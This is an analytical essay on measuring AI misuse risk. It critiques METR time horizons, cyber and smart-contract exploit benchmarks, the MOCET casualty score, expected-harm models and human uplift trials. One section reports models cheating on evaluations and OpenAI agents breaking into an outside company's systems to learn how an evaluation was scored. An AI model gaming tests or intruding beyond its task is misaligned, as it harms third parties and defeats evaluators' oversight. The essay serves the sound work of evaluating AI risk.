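Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time, α reflects the model's ability and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). In an invented example with α = 6, β = 0.6 and t in minutes, the 50% horizon is 2^10 = 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours, while the 80% horizon is 3.4 hours. News coverage usually reports the 50% horizon, but an attacker who gets one chance at a target would care more about the 80% horizon.

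The human times are the weakest part of the method. For METR's earlier set of 228 tasks, about four software engineers typically attempted each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful attempts. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid successes, METR used an expert's value instead, Nguyen and Fithian explain. Long tasks are the worst affected because they are expensive to time. Having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over $1 million, not including the cost of writing the tasks, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*.

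The shortage of long tasks makes the results for strong models very uncertain. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much errors in the human times matter. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that some people fail are harder than the successful times alone indicate. If all the times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

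If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. Evaluators can therefore trust the trend more than any model's level, which is a problem for safety decisions because capability thresholds are set as levels.

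Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, that equal jumps in the horizon may not be equal jumps in ability. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There could be another such range among longer tasks, in which case a few months of very fast growth in the horizon would reflect a smaller gain in ability than it seems to.

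### METR's November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues added new, harder tasks. In their November 2026 update, time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase a year, and public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers.

The same update found that capabilities were getting harder to measure. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them, so human performance is no longer much use as a benchmark. Longer tasks would help, but someone has to build and time them. METR also tried tasks with no simple check. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, Newsroom America reports. Models are improving on these tasks too, but measuring the improvement means relying again on human graders, who do not always agree.

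Tasks with checkable answers may also make models look more capable than they are. Developers can train a model by rewarding success automatically, which works best where success is easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

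In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own internal work and 41 times the one in Google's. The comparison is shaky because Naam converts scores on another index into METR-style horizons, and the companies' internal tasks may differ from METR's in many ways. Even a third of that gap would be important. An attacker's work is also messy, since documentation is missing, the target changes, and a mistake can alert the defenders.

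### Horizons for offensive cyber tasks

METR's time horizons don't transfer directly to misuse. Its tasks are largely software engineering and AI research, such as writing a function or training a classifier, so a 27-hour horizon on them doesn't mean that a model can carry out an attack that would take an expert 27 hours.

AISI has applied METR's method to its own cyber tasks. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI put the doubling time at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound, so progress may have been faster. That is growth of about 2.8 times a year, far slower than METR's latest figure, but AISI's data end in October 2025. The jump in models' results on AISI's cyber ranges since April 2026 suggests that the earlier trend underestimates current models.

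AISI didn't time people on these tasks. It used experts' estimates of how long each would take, which are much cheaper and probably good enough for the trend, for the reason ErnestScribbler's check showed, though the level is less certain. Some researchers ask a language model for the estimate instead. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how to predict human completion times, includes a prompt for estimating how many minutes an experienced security researcher would need for a capture-the-flag challenge, given its name, category and labelled difficulty. It includes a warning that such challenges often have time-consuming rabbit holes. A model could easily miss these, since it only reads about the challenge and doesn't attempt it.

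Using a model to estimate how long tasks take people would make measuring a cyber time horizon almost fully automatic. An evaluator should first time people on a sample of tasks, including some of the longest, and check whether the ratio of real to estimated time stays the same as tasks get longer. A constant ratio is easy to correct, but a ratio that changes with task length makes both the level and the trend of the time horizon wrong.

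### Measuring exploits in money

Some tests score an agent by how much it could steal. The usual targets are smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold cryptocurrency and pay it out under fixed rules. The evaluator makes a private copy of the blockchain as it stood on a past date, so nobody loses anything, then gives the agent a little starting money and lets it look for a flaw. The score is the gain in the agent's balance, converted to dollars, and needs no rubric. Dollars also seem a more direct measure of harm than a percentage, because the harm in question is theft.

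The total dollar amount can mislead because a few contracts hold most of the money. If one of ten vulnerable contracts holds $9 million and the others hold $100,000 each, a model that breaks only the large one scores $9 million, while a model that breaks the other nine scores $900,000. If the second model's successor breaks all ten, its score rises elevenfold for one extra success. Evaluators should report the number of contracts broken alongside the money, and check whether the trend holds without the largest contract.

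The score also depends on things unrelated to the model. If the price of a cryptocurrency doubles between the test date and the conversion, so does the score. A simulation can value stolen coins at the market price, even though selling them all at once might push that price down. If the evaluator chose contracts that people had already robbed, the total includes money that is already gone, and the model may have read about the thefts in training.

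A thief would care about profit, which includes the cost of looking:

expected profit per contract searched = share of contracts the agent can rob × average amount taken − cost of searching one contract

Suppose an agent can steal from 1 contract in 1,000, taking $5,000 on average. That is an average of $5 per contract searched. If each search costs $2, the attacker makes $3 per contract, and if it costs $6, the attacker loses $1. A test that includes only vulnerable contracts leaves out the cost of searching, so it can make an unprofitable attack look very profitable. As computing gets cheaper, the same attack can become profitable without any change in the model.

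Evaluators can also report what an attack costs, as AISI did with its $168 median. If some attempts fail, the fair figure is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so an agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at $100 each costs about $333 per success. AISI's figure covers only model usage, for a version without safeguards that ordinary customers can't use. It leaves out whatever an attacker must spend to get such a model.

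### Scoring without the intended skill

An automatic check usually confirms that the agent reached the goal, but not how it did so. RAND saw one model use progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. If the evaluator doesn't restore the target between runs, a weak model can get credit for a strong model's work.

Models also cheat in ways other than exploiting loopholes that the evaluator left by accident. METR had another AI system review GPT-5's reasoning from its tests and found many cases of cheating (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into an outside company's systems, and METR's investigation found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

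Recall is hard to detect because a model that remembers a published attack produces the same result as one that works it out. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Some of the difference may be due to recall, and some to the new flaws being harder. An evaluator could separate these effects by having experts rate the difficulty of both sets without knowing the models' scores.

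Most of the remedies take little effort. Evaluators can rebuild the target for every run, change the flag each time, keep the scoring program on a machine the agent can't reach, and have the software check for evidence of the intermediate steps. They can then use a language model to search the records of successful runs for shortcuts, and have people read the suspicious ones. This brings back an autograder, but its task is narrower than judging whether a plan would work.

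In a misuse test, evaluators should report two success rates, one for all runs and one for runs that used the intended skill, rather than just delete the runs in which a model cheated. A real attacker would be glad to use someone else's break-in, and RAND warns that agents could exploit partly repaired systems in this way. An agent that escapes its test environment has also shown a cyber skill, even if it isn't the one the task was meant to measure, so evaluators should treat the escape as a separate finding.

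## Converting scores into estimates of harm

Test scores mostly bear on one of the three terms in expected harm, the chance of success, and someone still has to judge what a given score implies about an attack. A success rate on a simulated network or a grade for a written plan doesn't show how much money attackers would steal or how many people they would hurt.

### How MOCET turns a plan into casualties

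Kim and Potluri designed MOCET to do the whole conversion automatically for chemical and biological attacks. A model writes a plan, and the method treats each step as something that either works or fails. To estimate a step's chance of success, it turns the text of the step into a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together. It then finds the 20 most similar items with known outcomes and takes the share that were successes. Multiplying these shares gives the chance that the whole plan works:

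P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The MOCET score is P times the average number of casualties in past events involving the same agent, so it represents expected casualties per attempt. The "cumulative" score multiplies that score by the number of attempts per year.

Kim and Potluri scored plans from Dolphin, the version of Llama 3 with weakened safeguards, and had two annotators with PhD-level training estimate how likely the same plans were to succeed. The last three rows of the table repeat the calculation with the annotators' estimates.

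| | Sarin | Anthrax |
|---|---|---|
| MOCET's chance of success | 0.82% | 1.18% |
| Average casualties per past event | 2,315 | 49.6 |
| Expected casualties per attempt | 19 | 0.58 |
| Expected casualties per year, at 30 attempts | 568 | 17.5 |
| Annotators' chance of success | 0.5% | 16.5% |
| Expected casualties per attempt | 12 | 8.2 |
| Expected casualties per year, at 30 attempts | 347 | 246 |

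The two methods roughly agree on sarin but differ fourteenfold on anthrax. Kim and Potluri call the scores order-of-magnitude estimates, but a fourteenfold difference is more than an order of magnitude. It also changes the priorities, because MOCET rates the sarin plan as about 32 times as dangerous as the anthrax plan, while the annotators' estimates make it only 1.4 times as dangerous. Nobody carried out either plan, so the annotators could be wrong instead of MOCET.

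The yearly totals are even less reliable. The 30 attempts are Kim and Potluri's figure for mass murders in the United States in 2017, so the calculation assumes that every mass murderer tries sarin, and then that every one tries anthrax. At a 0.82% success rate, 30 attempts a year would produce a successful sarin attack in the United States about every four years, but the paper counts only five major sarin events since 1975.

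"Casualties" here means deaths plus injuries. Kim and Potluri suggest comparing the yearly total with the 44,534 Americans who die in motor vehicle accidents, but that figure includes only deaths. Without injuries, the sarin total would fall from 568 to about 92.

### The claim of a 1% error

Kim and Potluri say that errors of about 10% in the step probabilities change the final score by only about 1%. If that were true, it would hardly matter that the step estimates are crude.

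The derivation shows how much the result changes when an evaluator replaces a set of varied probabilities with their average. It does not cover errors in estimating those probabilities, which may not cancel out as deviations from an average always do.

Even for deviations that cancel, 1% is too low for a long plan. The error is roughly half the squared deviation for every step, or n × 0.1² / 2, which is 1% for two steps and 10% for twenty. Here is what happens to an invented plan of 20 steps that each truly work 80% of the time:

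| Errors in the step estimates | Estimated chance for the plan | Compared with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15% | – |
| Half are 10% too high, half 10% too low | 1.04% | × 0.90 |
| All are 10% too low | 0.14% | × 0.12 |
| All are 10% too high | 7.8% | × 6.7 |

Random errors fall in between because they partly cancel. If each of 20 estimates is independently off by about 10%, their product is typically off by about 45% (0.1 × √20).

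The main worry is shared errors, because one method produces every estimate and its errors are likely to be similar throughout. A small difference at each step would be enough to explain the disagreement over anthrax. If that plan had 20 equally difficult steps, MOCET's estimate of 1.18% would correspond to an 80% chance of success at each step, and the annotators' 16.5% would correspond to 91%.

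There is good reason to expect errors of that size, because similar wording is weak evidence that a step is right. An instruction to store a sample at 4°C looks almost identical to one that says 40°C, but only one may keep the sample usable. Kim and Potluri checked their method on sets of examination questions, including WMDP, and found that it gave correct answers significantly higher values than incorrect ones. The values therefore contain some information, but this result doesn't show that steps with a value of 80% work 80% of the time, as the multiplication requires. A novice can also fail to carry out a step in the lab even when the written instruction is correct.

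### Skill, retries and other routes

Multiplying the steps' average chances only works if failures are independent, but the same person carries out every step, and skill helps throughout.

Suppose half of attackers complete each of a plan's 20 steps 95% of the time and the other half only 65% of the time. The average success rate is 80% per step, which implies a 1.15% chance of completing the whole plan. But the skilled half would complete it 36% of the time and the other half almost never, so the true average is about 18%, or 16 times as high.

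The solution is to estimate each step's chance of success given that the earlier steps have worked. In the example, this chance starts at 80% and rises to about 94% by the tenth step, because most of the attackers who get that far are skilled. Multiplying these conditional chances gives the exact chance that all the steps work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a general method for estimating harm from AI. MOCET can't use them, because it looks up each step separately.

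MOCET also assumes that the attacker never checks a fact, asks a follow-up question or picks the best of several plans, as Kim and Potluri acknowledge. Retrying a step can matter just as much. With one retry at each step, an 80% chance of success per step becomes 96%, and the chance of completing all 20 steps rises from 1.15% to 44%. This is the best case for the attacker, because it assumes they notice each failure and have enough material left to try again. Repeating a step won't help if it failed because the model's instruction was wrong.

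An attacker may also have several ways to complete a step. Murray and colleagues distinguish between routes that the attacker can try one after another and routes where choosing one rules out the rest. If two independent routes each work 20% of the time, the attacker has a 36% chance of completing the step in the first case and a 20% chance in the second. A single chain of steps can't represent the first case, so it understates the attacker's chance of success.

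All these omissions make MOCET's probabilities too low. The casualty averages contain some errors that make them too high and others that make them too low. Kim and Potluri list more than 20 ricin events with 11 casualties, an average of 0.55. Many of those attempts evidently hurt nobody, so the average already includes failures, and multiplying it by the probability of success counts failure twice.

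The sarin average probably has the opposite problem. It comes from events that killed at least 1,875 people in total. The cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks in Japan in 1994 and 1995 killed a little over 20 people, so most of the deaths probably came from attacks by governments, which are weak evidence of what a lone novice could do.

### Whether MOCET can still rank models

Kim and Potluri defend the score as "inherently a monotonic measurement" and therefore reliable for assessing safety measures, even if the absolute numbers are rough. FUSE defends its autograder in the same way, and this defence would be enough for many purposes if it held.

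The score rises if one step becomes more likely to work and nothing else changes, but it can mislead when used to compare models, because their plans differ in more than the quality of their steps. Suppose one model describes a procedure in 10 steps and another describes it more carefully in 20. If the method gives every step about an 80% chance of success, the first plan scores 11% and the second 1.15%, so the more helpful plan appears nine times less dangerous.

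Safety measures can cause the same error. If a safeguard makes a model leave out half of the necessary steps, the remaining plan is less useful to an attacker. But its score rises, because the score multiplies the chances of success for only the steps that are included, which in effect treats the missing steps as certain to succeed.

The ranking claim is also untested, because Kim and Potluri report a MOCET score for only one model, a version of Llama 3 with weakened safeguards. They conclude that weakening the safeguards unlocked the model's potential for misuse, but without a score for the standard version, the study can't show that the score detects the change.

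Evaluators could fix the plan-length problem by having experts list the necessary steps in advance. Every model's plan would then be scored on the same number of steps, and a missing step would count as zero unless the attacker could easily fill it in. This would bring back much of the expert work that MOCET was meant to avoid, although experts would do it only once per task. To test the ranking, evaluators could score several models' plans for harmless laboratory tasks and have people carry out those plans.

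### An expected-harm model for cyberattacks

MOCET doesn't subtract the harm that would happen without AI. An attacker who could have succeeded with a textbook counts in full. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, which proposes common danger thresholds for AI companies, include the subtraction. They calculate

extra harm = sum over attack types of exposure factor × (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

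The exposure factor depends on how people can access the model. It is 1 for a public service and 2 for a model anyone can download. If the company vets its customers, the factor ranges from 0.001 for unskilled attackers to 0.09 for the most capable states.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year and divide this among ten types of attack. They then estimate how many attempts a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add, and how often these would succeed. Three of the ten show how the calculation works:

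| | Password phishing | Ransomware against large companies | Disrupting critical infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year without AI | 80 million | 50,000 | 60 |
| Success rate | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $4 million | $3 billion |
| Yearly harm without AI | $80 billion | $100 billion | $18 billion |
| Extra attempts with AI | 16 million | 5,000 | 1.2 |
| Their success rate | 12% | 60% | 0.2% |
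| Extra yearly harm | $19.2 billion | $12 billion | $0.01 billion |

For all ten types, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year if the model is publicly available.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence for this estimate. Apart from the $500 billion, they assumed nearly every number, and they chose the baseline rows to add up to that total. The $500 billion has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and that uncertainty alone means the extra harm could be anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion.

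The estimate also depends little on the test score. It uses only one, Mythos Preview's success in 6 of 10 attempts on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. That score sets the 60% success rate for ransomware and data theft against large companies. If the model had never completed the network, Anterola and colleagues would still estimate about $49.9 billion in extra harm, mostly from phishing and other simple crimes. Nearly three-quarters of the total therefore comes from an assumption about how much more crime people would attempt.

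The 60% is doubtful too. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the success rates of the separate phases of an attack, they get 8.4%, about a seventh as much. They don't resolve the conflict. The two figures probably differ partly because The Last Ones is weakly defended, while the phase estimates come from a model of ransomware attacks on real businesses. Using 8.4% would cut the total only to about $52 billion, which again shows how little the total depends on the score.

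A larger omission is that the calculation counts only the extra attempts, although existing criminals could also use the model. If their success rates rose to the levels assumed for the new attempts, that would add about $96 billion, more than the original estimate. The calculation also leaves out defenders' use of AI, which could lower the estimate. If defenders prevented 75% of the extra harm from the simpler crimes, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

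Because of these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues firmly conclude only that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year. This conclusion holds under all the variations above, but the threshold is low. It is only 0.2% of the assumed baseline, and almost any guess about extra attempts would produce an estimate above it.

### Why biology gets no figure

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological attacks but choose not to assign values to its terms. For cybercrime, an evaluator can check each term against some data, such as breach reports and victim surveys. For sophisticated biological attacks by small groups, the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate of a complete attack, and the harm is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these values, but there is no record of attacks to check the estimates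 against.

They also couldn't find a test that had room for higher scores, was accepted by several organisations and covered the whole process from planning to release. The Virology Capabilities Test meets the first two conditions but covers only part of the process. Anthropic's trials with human participants cover more of it, but outsiders can't repeat them.

Because the chances of success at each stage are multiplied together, a large gain at one stage may do little if another remains very hard. Suppose planning succeeds 50% of the time and everything after it succeeds 1% of the time. Perfect planning advice would raise the overall chance of success only from 0.5% to 1%. Anterola and colleagues warn against taking too much comfort from this, since attackers may have several routes through a difficult stage, and laboratory automation may make the physical stages easier.

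MOCET fills in all three terms, using a count of mass murders, a measure of text similarity and an average over past attacks. Leaving them blank is better if readers would otherwise take the result as a measurement. But somebody still has to judge how worried to be about a new model, and that judgement is harder to inspect without a number. The alternative is to ask experts openly for the numbers and publish how far they disagree.

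### Asking experts what a score means

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to convert benchmark results into risk estimates for a single step of a cyberattack. They told experts that a criminal group attacking a large company had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then went through five tasks from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in order of difficulty. For each task, they estimated the group's chance of creating working malware if that task was the hardest its AI model could solve.

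The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve nearly all of Cybench. An evaluator could then estimate the probability for any new model from its Cybench score, without asking the experts again.

Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding what was asked. The experts worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions. On the fourth task, one group's final estimates were 55–60% and the other's were 33%. The first group thought a model able to solve such difficult problems would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought the challenges were too tidy to be much evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems.

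More Cybench results wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the groups interpreted the scores differently. Murray and colleagues instead suggest testing people with and without the model, or finding out why experts disagree about a test's relevance.

Anterola and colleagues note that models have since reached about 93% on Cybench, so the mapping now gives 40–65% for every leading model and can't distinguish between them.

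*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine complete types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has four parts: the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. The chance of success is the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

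Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates about ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed and revised their answers. To combine the answers, the researchers repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for every part of the model from that expert's ranges, and calculated the harm. This gives a spread of possible totals. Using one expert at a time also preserves any consistent pessimism or optimism in that expert's estimates.

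The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 while a quantity has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. The estimates are therefore most uncertain for very capable models, the ones evaluators worry about most.

Collecting estimates from experts is also slow. For one type of attack, each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds, and the researchers had to approach 43 people to recruit nine. Murray and colleagues estimated that each model of an attack takes up to a month of part-time work per expert.

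### Language models in place of experts

To save this effort, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to produce estimates for the other eight types of attack. They prompted it to answer as each of five expert personas. They could compare the model's estimates with those of human experts for ransomware attacks on small businesses, which both had assessed.

The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their quantity estimates were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so if two quantities are each 70% too low, the total is too small by a factor of about 11, even if every probability is correct. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'.

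Close agreement on the steps is therefore not enough to justify replacing experts. The human estimates may also be wrong, so the comparison shows only that the two sources differ.

The simulated experts also made mistakes. They sometimes estimated less harm from a model that could solve a harder task, although the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too. For two of the nine types of attack, their estimates implied that the AI models of late 2025 reduced harm. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that current tools would hinder attackers. The other cause was that the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which removed the rare, very costly outcomes and so lowered the average.

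The five personas agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but all five were the same model, so their agreement does not indicate confidence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the personas may have been too similar, and they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

A language model could still save time by estimating the probabilities if human experts supply the quantities. Each model of an attack has only three quantities, and they cause most of the disagreement. Evaluators should also ask the language model a few questions with known answers. Murray and colleagues tested a human reviewer in a similar way by secretly falsifying 3 of the 12 probabilities in one model of an attack, and the reviewer objected to all three. One reviewer is a very small sample, but the same test would cost almost nothing to run on a language model.

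### From a virology score to epidemic risk

Forecasters have estimated how AI capabilities could change biological risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test.

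Those figures imply at least 300 expected deaths a year without the capabilities and at least 1,500 with them, since each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people. The experts considered several capabilities together, so their estimates don't show how much of the increase comes from the one the virology score measures.

A conditional forecast can also reflect more than the effect of the model. If models match top virologists by 2028, AI has probably advanced quickly in other ways too, and experts may have taken that into account. Models have since scored higher on the Virology Capabilities Test than any individual expert tested, so evaluators can no longer treat the condition as remote, although outscoring individuals isn't the same as matching a team.

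GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* starts from an increase in what people can do, rather than from test scores. It supposes that AI raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points and also helps them plan an attack. It then uses historical cases, expert judgement and comparable events to estimate the risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters gave their own estimates for comparison. This approach avoids guessing what a test score means for a novice, but the size of that increase has to come from a human trial.

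The Forecasting Research Institute later connected its forecasts to the trial of 153 novices that found no significant gain from the models. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. After learning the results, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak. Evaluators who ask only subject experts to interpret scores may therefore get worse estimates than if they also asked superforecasters.

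The participants also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the risk of an outbreak would be twice as high. This is much less than proportional, and a simple calculation shows one way it could make sense. If novices account for a share f of the risk and only their part rises fivefold, the total becomes

(1 − f) + 5f = 1 + 4f

which equals 2 when f is 25%. The forecast therefore fits a view in which novices cause a quarter of the risk and the rest stays the same. An evaluator who multiplied the whole risk by five would overstate the increase in risk fourfold.

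## Testing the metric against human uplift trials and laboratory results

An automated score can help predict harm only if people do better at harmful tasks with models that score higher. Researchers can check this with human uplift trials, which are the best evidence available, although the results depend heavily on how the trial is designed.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about and randomly assign them to two groups. One group gets a model and internet access, and the control group usually gets only internet access. Both groups attempt the same task with the same time limit, and graders assess the results without knowing who had the model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a model may also be more skilled or persistent than those who don't.

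It isn't clear whether experts or novices gain more from using AI models. In OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on planning a biological threat. The model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. In a cybersecurity trial, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) tested 157 people at RAND for AISI. Models helped novices more on the easiest simulated attack, raising their completion by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 for people with technical skills.

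The materials given to the control group can matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues found that models helped novices on seven of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. The exception was a long virology design task, on which participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. The researchers had given all participants the published paper that the task was built on, so the control group did not have to find it. They suspect this removed most of the advantage of having a model, although they also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

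The control group can also use an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This design measures how much a new model improves on the last one, which is useful for a release decision. It can't measure how much AI helps in total, and several small gains in a row could add up to a large one.

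Safeguards also affect the result. In the cyber trial, models refused requests from half of the participants who had AI, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups, so the measured gain partly reflects their persistence.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the largest public trial in a real biology laboratory. Hong and colleagues ran it at the nonprofit Active Site from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Of these participants, 76 had only the internet, and 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

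The five tasks used harmless materials but required many of the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked. Before the researchers assigned them to groups, all participants had four hours of training in using language models.

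The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
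| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 |

Only four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The difference in cell growing came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%). This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested several outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests.

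Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true figure is above 1. This estimate uses more of the data, but the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the low completion rates.

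They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each. The group with models was ahead on 21 of them, but these results are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so an early lead carries forward. The task-by-task analysis is a better guide, and it gives a probability of between 81% and 96% that models helped people get further.

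The length of the trial and the definition of success also affected the results. Half of the people with models had grown cells successfully after about 31 days, compared with about 45 days for the internet group. In the virus task, the two groups were level (13.0% and 13.2%) on an intermediate measure, the share of cells that had taken up the new genes. On the final measure, the amount of virus produced, the group with models was ahead by 18.2% to 11.8%. The researchers lowered the threshold for the final measure after the trial, but before they knew who was in which group.

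Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the results give "some confidence there was not a large effect". That conclusion is fair if "large" means a fivefold gain, but the trial can't rule out a doubling. At the observed success rates, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

### Why the benchmarks predicted more

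The same models had done extremely well on tests. METR notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues had picked the three companies' models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA.

People who knew the field expected those scores to carry over to laboratory work. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts. The respondents predicted a completion rate for the core tasks of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. They were too optimistic about novices in general, and they expected models to raise the completion rate by 15 percentage points, whereas the trial found it about one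 point lower with models.

Part of the shortfall arises before any laboratory work begins. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Zhang and colleagues' novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. But on most of the question sets, the best model working alone beat the novices using models. On a molecular biology test, for example, the model scored 49.2% and the novices scored 25.3%. A benchmark measures how well a model answers questions written by experts, whereas a novice may ask a vaguer question or reject a correct answer.

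Another obvious explanation is that hands-on skill can't be learned from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models helped less, while those without access increasingly thought models would have helped.

Yet the results don't fit this explanation very well. The evidence of a gain was strongest for growing cells, which depends heavily on manual technique. The group with models did slightly worse at assembling DNA, even though that task begins with a problem people can solve entirely on a computer.

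*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) uses the participants' chat records and notebooks to find out what went wrong with the DNA task. Of the 77 people with access to models, 60 requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but many had requested several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

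That changes the estimate of how hard the manual work is. The 12 people who succeeded represent a 21% success rate if 56 people had a workable plan, but 41% if only 29 did. Bad advice from the models was therefore part of the problem. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

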